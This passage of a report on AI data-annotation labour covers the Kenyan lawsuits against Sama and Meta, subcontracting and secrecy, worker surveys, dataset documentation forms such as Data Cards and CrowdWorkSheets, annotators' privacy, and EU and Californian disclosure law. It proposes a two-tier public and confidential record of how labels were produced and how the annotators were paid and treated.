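The Kenyan lawsuits against Sama and Meta mainly concern people who moderated Facebook posts, work that Sama gave up in March 2023. They are relevant to annotation too, because moderators' decisions also become training data for automatic filters, as Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*.

An earlier TIME investigation by Perrigo led to one lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a vote by workers to form a union, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*. In a later claim, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings (roughly $28 million) from Meta and Sama's Kenyan company, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. A worker in that case accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing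 people who did not conform. In *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, Nabiswa describes more than 100 former workers who want someone held responsible for their conditions.

Meta has argued that it was not responsible for Kenyan workers hired through another firm, so who employed them is one of the main points in dispute. An auditor would learn more from a record of who set the targets, approved the working hours and could remove a worker from the project than from the name on the contract.

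On November 17, 2026, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the dispute over who should be accountable was still unresolved. Kenya's parliament has considered a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability. Fairwork reports that 35 workers went to court to challenge the bill.

### Subcontractors, secrecy and closed accounts

Even finding the right companies to audit can be difficult. Silva searched public sources and found at least 30 vendors that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone appeared to use 18. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they had used for their AI models, so the list is probably incomplete.

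Vendors may also subcontract the work. In WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli describes chains in which an American company hires a Chinese platform, which hires a Japanese one. An auditor who checked the American company's payroll would find none of the annotators on it.

The same can happen within one country. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google's AI products, employs some directly and others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. These firms' temporary staff often get no paid holidays, and their contractors often get no paid time off at all. An audit limited to GlobalLogic's own employees would miss both groups, even if they rated the same answers as those employees.

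Project code names make it harder to trace work from the annotator back to the client. An annotator who knows a project only as "Pillbox Bratwurst" cannot tell a union or a court which client ordered it. Confidentiality agreements also discourage annotators from comparing what they know. One American worker complained that such an agreement prevented her from describing her job properly on her CV.

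Clients have legitimate reasons to keep annotators' tasks confidential, because the tasks can reveal what a company is building. When Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in 2025, Google moved to end its work with Scale, reportedly because it did not want Meta to learn about its plans. But this risk gives little reason to hide wages, hours or the number of people a vendor has suspended.

Records can also become unavailable when a platform closes a worker's account. Privacy International reports that Remotasks left the Kenyan market suddenly and that annotators there had no way to recover wages for hours of unpaid work. In the US, a former worker for Outlier, another Scale AI platform, described a three-month suspension for breaking unspecified community guidelines. Support staff sent what looked like an automatic reply, and the suspension ended only when a friendly manager intervened. Workers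 who lose their accounts this way may also lose access to their task history, which could be their best evidence of what the platform owes them. Regular downloads of that history would let annotators keep a copy.

### What workers have documented

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the work of the Alphabet Workers Union, which belongs to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), and the campaign group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) published the results that September. The main findings on pay and conditions were:

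- The median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week.
- Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent received pay for such time.
- Just over half had taken unpaid tests to qualify for work.
- Platforms or employers had suspended 31 percent, and 88 percent of those people received no pay while suspended.
- Sixty-two percent said their employer offered no mental health support.

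We can use the first two figures to estimate how much unpaid waiting might lower hourly pay. Someone who works 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour earns $435. Three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce their effective hourly pay to about $13.59, and eight would reduce it to about $11.76. Of the 22 people who had worked out their pay this way, 16 believed it had sometimes fallen below the minimum wage.

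Time limits also reduced pay. A man who checked videos for the vendor Telus said that if he spent ten minutes on a task with a five-minute limit, he was paid for only five. His account doesn't establish how often this happens, but it gives auditors a reason to compare the time allowed for tasks with the time workers take.

The organisers tested the survey on union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may exaggerate how common the problems are. But other dissatisfied workers may not have answered because they feared breaking a confidentiality agreement. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, putting independent contractors at 23 percent of the sample in one place and 19 percent in another. The survey is good evidence that these practices exist at several American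 vendors, but we can't use it to estimate what share of American data workers they affect.

Researchers can also recruit participants through the platforms themselves. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European survey that researchers posted as a small task on several platforms. More than 5,000 people completed it, many of them highly educated. This method reaches people outside unions and campaign groups, but it misses people whose accounts a platform has closed and the staff of outsourcing firms.

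Pidoux and colleagues worked with the African Content Moderators Union, whose officers are among the paper's authors. They relied partly on union members' knowledge of the industry to identify 17 major outsourcing firms operating in 43 African countries. They also surveyed 81 workers, who reported short contracts, routine overwork and wages below national averages. The researchers designed the questions to serve the union's goals, so the survey is better suited to campaigning than to measuring typical conditions. But they probably could not have mapped the firms without the members' knowledge, because these companies rarely disclose whom they work for.

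The Data Labelers Association in Nairobi had about 800 members by October 2025. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), the association's vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, described spending whole days outlining wounds in photographs of dead people without any mental health support. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, labelled pornography for eight hours a day and then worked a second job posing as an AI companion in sexual chats. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the association is campaigning for better pay and mental health care and against strict confidentiality agreements.

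The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project started by DAIR, helps workers publish their own accounts as essays, podcasts and comics. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, mentions a recent account by Susana Opazo in Chile, who films her housework so that companies can train robots. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Data Workers' Inquiry* says the project has documented firms recruiting refugees and people from Kenyan slums. In Germany, the project found migrants whose residence permits depended on their contracts. Payroll records would not show that an annotator could not afford to refuse a task or risked deportation by resigning, so an auditor needs confidential interviews as well as company records.

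### Good pay and flexible hours

Pay for annotation varies widely, even within one company. Outlier has advertised work for experts in biology, Malay and computer programming at $30 to $50 an hour, while Dawn reports that Remotasks pays around one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI, which owns both platforms, says its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. An average across the company's workers would hide this variation, which is another reason to examine pay by task and country.

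Many American workers in the CWA and TechEquity survey valued working from home and choosing their hours. About a third had a disability, and some could not have managed an ordinary office job. For these people, an audit that led a vendor to close its remote projects could do more harm than good. But they also wanted better pay and conditions, and a flexible schedule does not require unpaid waiting or suspensions without a reason.

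Accurate records would also help good employers. A vendor that pays for training and waiting time will look expensive beside one that advertises the same hourly rate and pays for neither. If both had to report workers' earnings for all hours worked, clients could see what they were getting for the higher price.

### What official records would add

An official annotation record may still be necessary, even though journalists and workers uncovered most of these problems without one. TIME's investigation relied on payslips, contracts and billing documents that somebody had shown the magazine and that Sama and OpenAI had not published. Without them, the story would have been four anonymous workers' word against a company's denial.

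With official records, an auditor could have checked whether the four workers were typical of the three dozen on the project, used task logs to settle the dispute over workload, and compared Sama with OpenAI's other vendors, if there were any. Somebody could also have acted sooner than January 2023, when TIME published its findings, about ten months after Sama had delivered its last labels to OpenAI.

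Publicity sometimes improves conditions. The platforms in Fairwork's 2025 ratings made 56 changes after the previous edition, and Sama changed its rules on unpaid overtime because workers had described the problem to researchers. How much publicity helps depends largely on whether anyone can make a company keep its promises. Fairwork can lower a company's score but cannot order it to open its offices or repay wages.

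Clients have more power because they can take their business elsewhere. In 2024 Google ended a contract that had provided about 30 percent of Appen's revenue. A year earlier, American workers on the project had won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, and the timing does not prove that the pay rise was the reason. Still, other vendors could reasonably conclude that higher labour costs might lose them a client. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi because it had lost a Meta contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). That was about a third of its Kenyan workforce.

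Clients could use the same power to protect workers. Amazon already screens the annotation vendors it recommends to its cloud customers. Silva found that Amazon checks the vendors' cybersecurity and whether their employees sign confidentiality agreements, but found no sign that it checks labour conditions. Fairwork now offers a certification scheme that encourages clients to write labour standards into their contracts with vendors. Another audit follows one or two years later.

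Such a contract could give auditors access to payroll, task logs and workers, and require the vendor to pay any wages it owed. It could also make the client pay if the vendor refused or disappeared. Annotators whose platform had left the country could then claim from the client, which would have a financial reason to check the records before the platform left.

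## What should a record contain, and could keeping it harm annotators?

An auditor who has the right to inspect a vendor's files will learn little if nobody recorded the relevant facts. Researchers have proposed several standard forms for recording these facts, but none fully covers both the labels and the treatment of the people who produced them. A fuller record could also harm annotators by making them identifiable or giving managers another way to monitor them. Whoever designs a record therefore has to decide who may read each part.

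### Five forms compared

In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for collections of language, and Gebru and others proposed datasheets, a list of questions for the creators of any dataset. In *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared six early documentation forms and applications of them. Four covered the make-up of the team, three covered pay, two covered the formal instructions for annotation, and only one covered how people settled discrepancies. Miceli and colleagues name datasheets among the forms concerned with fair pay, but not data statements, which deal with annotators' characteristics and training.

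Three later forms are more detailed. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe a 31-theme template they developed at Google. *CrowdWorkSheets*, by Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), sets out 25 questions for teams that use crowd workers. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group whose members include AI companies and campaign organisations, has a draft form for companies that buy annotation, called the *Transparency Template*. The form turns the group's five guidelines on buying annotation into questions for each project team, and adds eight questions for the company as a whole.

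| Form | People and pay | Guidelines and aggregation | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data statements | Annotators' characteristics and roles | Training | Explaining a model |
| Datasheets | Who collected the data and how they were compensated | How the creators processed the data | Explaining a model |
| Data Cards | How people labelled the data; pay is not a separate theme | Instructions to labellers; policies on differences between raters | Explaining a model |
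| CrowdWorkSheets | How the team chose annotators; group statistics; the platform; the amount of pay and any standard behind it | The exact instructions; patterns of disagreement; how individual answers became final labels | Explaining a model, with a start on a labour audit |
| Partnership on AI template | Types of contract; countries; living wage; unpaid time; appeals; distressing material | Whether the team tested its instructions; no question on aggregation | A labour audit |

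The Partnership on AI template requires much more detail about pay than CrowdWorkSheets. A team could complete the pay questions in CrowdWorkSheets by stating an hourly rate and the minimum wage it had consulted. Under the Partnership on AI template, the team must also say whether it counted the time workers spend on training, reading instructions and finding tasks, and whether workers are paid for all the work they complete. Those factors explained the lower real wage in the earlier pay audit example. The company must also state what percentage of its annotators it hires directly and what percentage come through contractors, vendors or platforms.

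A company could fill in the whole template without helping anyone explain its model. The template covers annotators' skills and locations but not their relevant beliefs or experience. It also covers whether the company gave annotators tested instructions, but does not require the company to publish them.

Neither form has a question about how long annotators had for each item, how often reviewers changed or rejected their answers, or when the guidelines changed. These facts matter for explaining a model and for checking wages.

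### What happened when teams filled them in

Pushkarna and colleagues worked with 12 teams to produce 22 Data Cards. One card describes 100,000 photographs in which annotators drew boxes around people and judged their apparent gender and age. It showed that annotators had marked about 40 percent of the apparent ages as "unknown". Internal reviewers couldn't tell whether that was acceptable, so they began asking what criteria the annotators had used for "unknown" under their guidelines.

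The card gives much less detail about the annotators. It describes them as compensated workers in India whom the creators recruited through vendors, but it names no vendor and gives no rate of pay, so an auditor could not calculate a wage.

Some teams copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template, and copied its errors too. Others deleted questions they thought irrelevant or wrote "N/A" when they weren't sure of the answer. Readers of the cards wanted to know whether missing information was unknown or proprietary. A form could offer "unknown", "withheld" and "does not apply" as separate answers. An outsider could then tell a lost record from a secret one, if the company answered honestly.

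Google and IBM have piloted dataset documentation, according to Miceli and colleagues, and NeurIPS requires a datasheet for new datasets submitted to its datasets track. A requirement alone may not achieve much, since the 2022 ACL checklist had no clear immediate effect on reporting. There is less evidence about the labour questions. When Partnership on AI published its template, it was still asking companies and workers whether it was feasible to monitor and report the answers.

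### From documenting datasets to documenting production

A datasheet describes a dataset at one moment, but clients change their guidelines, and vendors relabel old data and lose experienced staff. Miceli and colleagues therefore propose documenting production as it happens. Their work with the firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia also showed how much a record's contents depend on who designs it.

In 2019 the Buenos Aires firm used its records mostly to measure workers' performance. It counted each person's errors, and its quality department published the results on a company-wide "scoreboard". After the researchers criticised this, the firm created a wiki for each project, covering the project's goals, tools and lessons learned. Clients soon asked for additions. One team leader said his staff had gone from documenting nothing to documenting everything, and another wondered whom she was documenting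 for. Some workers did not know they could read the wikis, and others had no access because clients wanted the details kept confidential.

By 2021, the Sofia firm had changed its business and was sending 90 percent of its projects to workers in Syria through a partner organisation there. Its managers drafted three forms: one to agree the scope of a project, one to describe the dataset and one to review the work afterwards. All three were in English, which most of the Syrian workers could not read.

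In one workshop, three researchers from a university that was a client of the firm played the part of annotators and said they would need to know the categories, the difficult cases and the required precision. The real annotators also wanted to know how much they would earn, and whether the data could harm the people shown in it or distress the people labelling it.

Pay was hard to predict because the firm divided a client's payment equally among the team, and workers had no say in the team's size. For example, if a client paid $600, each worker would get $100 on a team of six but $60 on a team of ten. Workers could not calculate their earnings from a record of the project's total price unless it also included the team's size.

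Across the two firms, workers wanted the record to include:

- the client, the product it was building and the intended use of the data;
- the members of the team and the pay for the project;
- the categories, difficult cases, and standards for accepting or rejecting work;
- a dated history of changes to the instructions;
- a warning about violent or offensive material;
- a review at the end, including whether the pay had matched the effort.

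The Syrian workers, who were paid per project, cared most about pay. They wanted the record to show what a project paid but to keep each person's earnings private. The workers in Buenos Aires, who had fixed salaries, cared more about clients' expectations because these affected their performance reviews.

The presence of managers may also explain part of this difference. The Buenos Aires firm declined to hold a session for workers alone, citing scheduling problems. The Syrian workers had one and used it to talk about earning a living wage. A company that consults annotators about its records only in front of their managers may therefore not hear their main complaint.

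### GENDIS, a recent example

*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually full record of a small project. Nine annotators, three each in India, Kenya and Nigeria, labelled YouTube comments from their own countries. They decided whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether negatively, positively or neutrally. Three people labelled each of the 9,600 comments. The researchers published the guidelines, the rule for combining answers and the individual labels.

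They also published daily pay rates, because they thought it was not enough to say that annotators had been paid. The table adds an hourly figure, assuming an eight-hour paid day.

| Country | Ages of the three annotators | Daily pay | Hourly pay, if a day is eight hours | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | All 20–29 | $4.40 | $0.55 | 0.77 |
| Kenya | One 20–29, two 30–39 | $10.47–$13.92 | $1.31–$1.74 | 0.72 |
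| Nigeria | Two 30–39, one 40–49 | $8.60 | About $1.08 | 0.47 |

An auditor would need to know how long the paid day actually was, which the paper does not report. It also does not compare the pay rates with a minimum or living wage. The researchers took the rates from an institution's scale for short-term consultants, but that does not show the rates were fair.

The hours worked are also hard to interpret. Each annotator spent about 10 to 12 hours on the task. If that covers all 3,200 comments from their country, they spent 11 to 14 seconds on each, which seems very fast for comments that often mix languages. But one caption in the appendix refers to 1,000 comments per country, and the paper mentions a second round of data. If the hours cover only a first round of 1,000 comments, the annotators spent 36 to 43 seconds on each. A record of dates and hours for each batch would have shown which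 comments the hours cover.

The record helps more with explaining the labels. Agreement was much lower in Nigeria, possibly because of the languages the annotators knew. They reported knowing English, Hausa and Yoruba, but Igbo appeared in about 7 percent of the Nigerian comments. They disagreed, for example, about the Igbo phrase *nwanyi oma*, which means "good woman".

The Indian team's results make this explanation less convincing. Its members mainly knew English, Hindi and Bengali, and 11 percent of the comments they labelled contained Tamil, yet they agreed with each other far more. Koch and colleagues think many of the disputed comments are ambiguous, and the Nigerian annotators also disagreed about English phrases such as "big boy". Readers can weigh these possibilities only because the researchers published the annotators' languages and individual labels.

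### Recognising people in a small panel

Koch and colleagues described each team as a whole because they feared that readers might recognise individuals. But each team had two women and one man, recruited through professional networks, so a colleague who knew the field might still guess who the man on a team was. The paper does not link anyone's age or gender to particular labels, so the guess alone would not reveal how he had judged a comment.

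Larger panels can have the same problem. Suppose a client publishes the country, gender and age band of each of 24 annotators, using three countries, two genders and four age bands, which gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible combinations. If the annotators fall into these at random, the chance that nobody shares a given person's combination is (23/24)²³, or about 38 percent. We would therefore expect about nine of the 24 people to have a combination that nobody else has. Anyone who knew these three facts about one of those nine could find that person's entry.

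Publishing less detail reduces the risk. With two age bands and no gender, there are only six combinations, and we would expect fewer than one person to have a unique combination. But readers could no longer see whether the panel included any older women. A client could keep the detailed combinations for auditors and publish only those that describe at least, say, five people.

Pseudonymous identifiers should change between projects, so that nobody can assemble a long history of an annotator's judgments. But this also prevents researchers from checking whether an annotator behaved similarly in other projects. Pseudonyms give less protection to annotators who write text, since Geva and colleagues found that a model could often recognise prolific writers from their sentences.

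Díaz and colleagues warn about identification too, and CrowdWorkSheets requests group statistics instead of individual profiles. In their imaginary example, a team asks annotators for demographic information to study disagreement between groups, but promises to stop anyone linking it to their responses. The team could not fully keep that promise and still do the analysis. It could more realistically promise to let only a few named researchers see the link and to delete it on a stated date. After that, nobody could analyse the groups again.

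Annotators should also be free not to answer. GENDIS had an optional questionnaire, which eight of the nine people completed. The researchers described the ninth from their own knowledge, which filled a gap in the record but weakened that person's choice not to answer. Recording "declined to answer" would have respected the choice but left the description of the Kenyan team less complete, since one refusal in a panel of three removes a third of the information.

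### Categories that don't travel

Demographic categories can mean different things in different countries. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, note that many image datasets use American racial categories, which fit poorly in countries such as Brazil, where colour is seen as a continuum. An annotator in São Paulo who had to choose from an American list might pick a category that nobody there would use to describe her, and readers would misunderstand a record that looked complete.

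The founder of the Sofia firm told Miceli and colleagues about a similar problem. A client had ordered photographs of faces from five "ethnicities": Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. She thought it very debatable whether these categories could classify everyone in the world. A form that records only whether a dataset contains racial categories would leave out her objection. It would also need to record who chose the categories and why.

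Andrews and colleagues mainly discuss the people in photographs, but they also recommend recording annotators' pronouns, age and ancestry. People could report their ancestry by choosing one or more of the United Nations' world regions, and add their own description where the choices don't fit. Ancestry recorded this way is easier to compare between countries than race. But somebody has to read and code the open answers, and ancestry can be a poor guide to experience. An annotator in Lagos and one whose family has lived in London for three generations might both choose Western Africa.

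Even accurate categories can encourage stereotypes. A reader who sees that the Nigerian team disagreed most might draw a conclusion about Nigerians in general from a team of three. Koch and colleagues warn that such small panels cannot show whether any demographic characteristic caused disagreement. It is safest to start with facts directly relevant to the task, such as the languages an annotator reads, and to collect race or religion only for a specific reason.

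### Complaints and retaliation

A record that names annotators could expose those who criticise a client. Díaz and colleagues cite reports that Amazon suspended some Mechanical Turk accounts after their owners spoke negatively about the company. They also note that clients on the platform can block workers who offer feedback. Both examples give workers reason to be careful, but neither involved an annotation record, so we can't infer from them how often documentation would lead to punishment.

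Ordinary quality records can also harm annotators. At the Buenos Aires firm, a checker recorded who had made each mistake, even when the team had corrected it before the client noticed. Such a log would help explain how the labels changed, but a manager could use it against someone who had followed unclear instructions. To help separate these uses, researchers could study the changes with workers' names replaced by pseudonyms, and the firm could agree not to use the research log for discipline. Workers would still have to trust the firm to keep that agreement unless an auditor could check its personnel decisions.

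Andrews and colleagues recommend anonymous feedback forms, which protect people who complain, but an auditor cannot ask an anonymous person for payslips or arrange for a vendor to repay them. For complaints about wages, it would be better to give the person's name to an independent auditor and withhold it from the client and vendor, though this works badly if only one annotator could have made the complaint.

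Some annotators may want to be named. Andrews and colleagues argue that dataset creators should recognise them as contributors instead of treating them as anonymous labour. Credit could help annotators find better work, so they should be able to choose whether to be named, even after their contract has ended. CrowdWorkSheets also includes a question about whether annotators can later withdraw their data. Allowing withdrawal means someone has to keep the key that connects names to pseudonyms, and that key is itself a privacy risk. Removing labels from the dataset would not remove their effect on models already trained on them.

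### Secrecy and expense

Client confidentiality can limit what vendors record and share. The Sofia firm's founder found it hard to preserve what her staff had learned from one project without revealing a client's methods. When annotators at the Buenos Aires firm asked for the complete wikis, managers replied that clients often wanted the contents restricted.

One remedy is to let annotators and auditors read the full guidelines under a confidentiality agreement while the public sees a summary. The agreement should cover the client's product and leave workers free to discuss their pay and conditions. This arrangement protects most trade secrets, but the public has to trust the auditor. A summary may also be too vague to explain the labels, as the control group in Röttger and colleagues' experiment showed. Clients could reduce that problem by publishing the full text once the product is on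 sale or the project is no longer sensitive.

Documentation adds labour to any job, and proportionally more to a small one. The Buenos Aires firm's analyst gave the example of a client who buys 80 hours of work, which the firm spends another 20 hours documenting, adding 25 percent to the labour. The same 20 hours would add 1 percent to a 2,000-hour project. Her figures were only an illustration, but they show why a form that suits a year-long contract may be unreasonable for a two-week one.

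Somebody also has to pay for those hours. An intern auditing the Sofia firm said it would document more if customers demanded it, but had never heard of a customer doing so. An engineer at an American start-up said documentation was a lower priority than many other tasks. If clients want a fuller record but do not pay for it, the extra work falls on the vendor's staff, as it did in Buenos Aires. A contract could list documentation as paid work and allow time for it in the deadline.

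Vendors have one strong reason of their own to keep records. The Sofia firm wrote down the agreed scope of each project so clients could not add requirements later. A dated log of instructions could protect annotators in the same way. If a client rejects labels that followed last week's guidelines, the log shows that the client changed the rule and should pay for the extra work.

Software can easily record times, versions and original answers, but it will miss much of the reasoning. A team leader in Buenos Aires pointed out that people share a lot of knowledge in everyday conversation, and suggested saving it in a spreadsheet, an e-mail or a chat. The Data Cards teams found questions about the reasons for decisions the hardest to answer, although those answers helped readers most in judging risks. Writing a short note when settling a difficult case would probably take less work than reconstructing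 the reason months later.

### A minimum record in two tiers

These forms and experiences suggest a minimum record with a public tier and a confidential one. Auditors would have access to the confidential tier, and annotators to their own entries in it.

| Subject | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended use; who chose the categories and why | The client's name and product, where these are secret |
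| Guidelines | The text or a full summary; the exact question; dates of changes | Every version; annotators' questions and the answers |
| Annotators | Number, countries, languages and relevant experience, in groups large enough to protect individuals; method of recruitment | Voluntary personal details, linked to pseudonymous identifiers |
| Labels | How reviewers checked answers and how the team combined them; individual labels where this is safe | Original answers, changes, rejections, time spent and batch numbers |
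| Pay | The basis of pay; the range of real hourly earnings by country, including unpaid time; the local minimum and living wage | Payslips, hours, deductions and unpaid work |
| Employment | Types of contract and the share of annotators under each | Contracts, and the names of all vendors and subcontractors |
| Safety and appeals | Warnings and support; numbers of appeals and their results | Each person's exposure to harmful material; individual complaints |

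The vendor should not hold the only copy of the confidential tier, because its records could disappear when it leaves a country or closes an account. An independent auditor could keep a second copy, but would need secure storage and a date for deleting it. If only two people in a country worked on a project, either could use a published pay range to work out what the other earned, so their figures belong in the confidential tier.

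Annotators should be able to review the record before publication, in their own language, on paid time and without managers present. They are the most likely to notice that it omits an unpaid meeting or a change the client made by chat. Keeping a record need not be a large task for a small academic project. GENDIS already contains most of the public tier, and adding the length of a paid day, any unpaid time and the local minimum and living wages would fill its main gaps on pay.

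## What does the law require companies to record?

European and Californian laws require companies to record or disclose some of the facts in this minimum record, but no single law covers both the labels and the people who produced them. AI laws mostly cover where training data came from and how companies prepared it. Labour and privacy laws cover employment status, hours, income and personal data. Some of the most relevant duties have not yet taken effect.

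| Law | Facts that companies must record or disclose | Who can see them | Mainly useful for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Origin of the data; labelling procedures | Regulators and approved assessors | Explaining a model | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A summary of the training data | Anyone | Explaining a model | In force |
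| California's AB 2013 | A summary of the training datasets, including types of label | Anyone | Explaining a model | In force |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Number and status of workers; average hours and income; reasons for suspensions | Authorities and workers' representatives; workers for decisions about themselves | Labour protection | Due in national law by December 2, 2026 |
| EU due diligence directive | Evidence of checks on suppliers | Regulators; the public sees an annual statement | Labour protection | Starts in July 2029 |
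| EU privacy law (GDPR) | A copy of the personal data held about someone | That person | Labour protection | In force |

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act sets its most detailed data rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The current wording of *Article 10*, published by the European Commission, requires developers to manage their data in a way that suits the system's purpose, and explicitly includes annotation and labelling. Developers must also consider their assumptions about what the data measure and look for biases that could lead to discrimination.

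Suppose annotators mark thousands of CVs "suitable" or "unsuitable", and a company trains software on the results. Under Article 10, the company would have to think about what "suitable" was supposed to mean and check, for example, whether the labels disadvantaged women. If they did, the company would probably need the labelling guidelines and some facts about the annotators to find out why. But the article does not mention annotators' backgrounds, working time or pay.

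Article 10 also requires data to be free of errors as far as possible. This standard is sensible when an annotator misreads a date on a CV, but it is harder to apply when careful annotators disagree about whether an applicant is suitable. A company could nominally meet it by deleting the minority's answers.

A different part of the Act, the European Commission's *Annex IV*, lists what a high-risk system's technical documentation must contain, including the origin of the data, how the company selected it and the "labelling procedures". The annex uses the word "datasheets", like Gebru and others' form, but gives no detail about labelling procedures. A company might write that three people labelled each CV and the majority decided, but leave out the guidelines, the time limit and the annotators' countries. The rules for testing are stricter, since test reports need a date and the signatures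 of the people responsible.

The public will not see this documentation. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026. Under that regulation, the documentation must give national authorities and notified bodies (organisations approved to assess products) enough information to judge whether a system complies. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain it when their work requires it. An equality body investigating the recruitment software could read how the company had labelled the CVs. In some countries a labour inspectorate might also qualify, but the file would not include wages.

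Annotation vendors may have to supply some of this information. The amended Act requires a written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and any company whose tools, services or processes go into it. The agreement must specify the information the developer needs to comply with the Act, and breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. Annotation seems to count as such a service. If it does, developers will have a legal reason to ask vendors how they labelled the data, but no similar reason to ask for workers' payslips.

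### A postponed start

Most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but will now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for enforcing the Act.

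The later date also exempts more systems. Recruitment software that goes on sale in November 2027 will be exempt from these duties unless its design later changes significantly. Developers of systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Annotators are probably already labelling data for products that will fall under the rules. If a developer waits until late 2027 to ask about labelling procedures, the vendor may have overwritten the original answers, or the people who remembered the difficult cases may have left.

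The July regulation lets the EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, order a company to keep documents. During an inspection, its officials can also examine the company's books and question staff. However, they can enter only premises inside the EU, which rules out an annotation office in Nairobi. The AI Office may also use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it could not use evidence of unpaid wages to pursue the employer.

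Companies that want to study their annotators must also follow the rules on sensitive data, such as race and political opinions. The amended Act lets developers use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A developer might be able to use this rule to compare the labels of different groups of annotators. But it could not share the data, and would have to delete it once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended, whichever came first. These limits protect annotators' privacy, but they would also stop an independent auditor from repeating the comparison. Annotators' explicit consent is another possible legal basis, provided they can refuse without losing work.

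### The public summary for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training data. They must complete the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before they put a model on the EU market. The duty began on August 2, 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began.

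The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary must cover every stage of training, including the later stages in which developers adjust a model's behaviour. It must therefore cover preference data and example answers written by people. A developer that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

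The form divides data by source: public datasets, private datasets, material collected from websites, data from the developer's own users, synthetic data made by AI models, and anything else. Paid annotation has no category of its own. A dataset bought from a vendor would probably count as a private dataset from a third party. The developer has to list such a dataset only if its existence is publicly known, and can otherwise describe it in general terms. A description such as "Comparisons of chatbot answers, obtained from commercial suppliers" might be enough, although readers would not learn from it who compared the answers or what the workers were told to look for.

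The rule for synthetic data is stricter. A developer that trains its model on answers from another company's general-purpose model must name that model if it is already on the market, but may not have to name the vendor when it trains on answers that people wrote for one.

This difference partly reflects the summary's purpose. The Commission wants it to help copyright holders and people whose personal data companies have used, and to support research, fair competition and checks on the diversity of data. The Commission does not list protecting annotators among these aims. It also says it limited the required detail to protect trade secrets, including how developers select and prepare their data. Developers can add information voluntarily, so they could publish their guidelines or pay rates on the same form.

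Few companies published summaries in the first few months. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report finding five by January 12, 2026. None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models since the official form appeared. The search ended more than six months before the AI Office could impose fines, so it is weak evidence of how many companies comply today. Blankvoort and colleagues also created 242 measures of a summary's quality. Because these measures follow the official form, a summary could do well on all of them and still leave out annotators' wages.

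### California's disclosure law

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to post information about their training data. It covers systems that people in California can use and that were released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so a developer cannot leave out human feedback and describe only the text a model first learned from.

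AB 2013 requires developers to give a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, any cleaning or processing, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. It is more specific than the EU form in one respect, because developers must describe the types of label in any labelled dataset. A company might therefore disclose that annotators had ranked answers for helpfulness. This would help readers tell whether the annotators had been judging helpfulness or harm, a difference that greatly changed the reward models in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment. But the law does not require developers to disclose the annotators' guidelines, countries or pay, or the rule for combining their answers.

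### Platform workers in Europe

The EU's Platform Work Directive is much closer to a labour audit. It applies to online platforms that organise paid work using automated monitoring or decisions, which probably includes most large annotation platforms. An outsourcing firm whose team leaders assign and check the work by hand might fall outside it. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country missed the deadline, workers generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a dispute with a private company.

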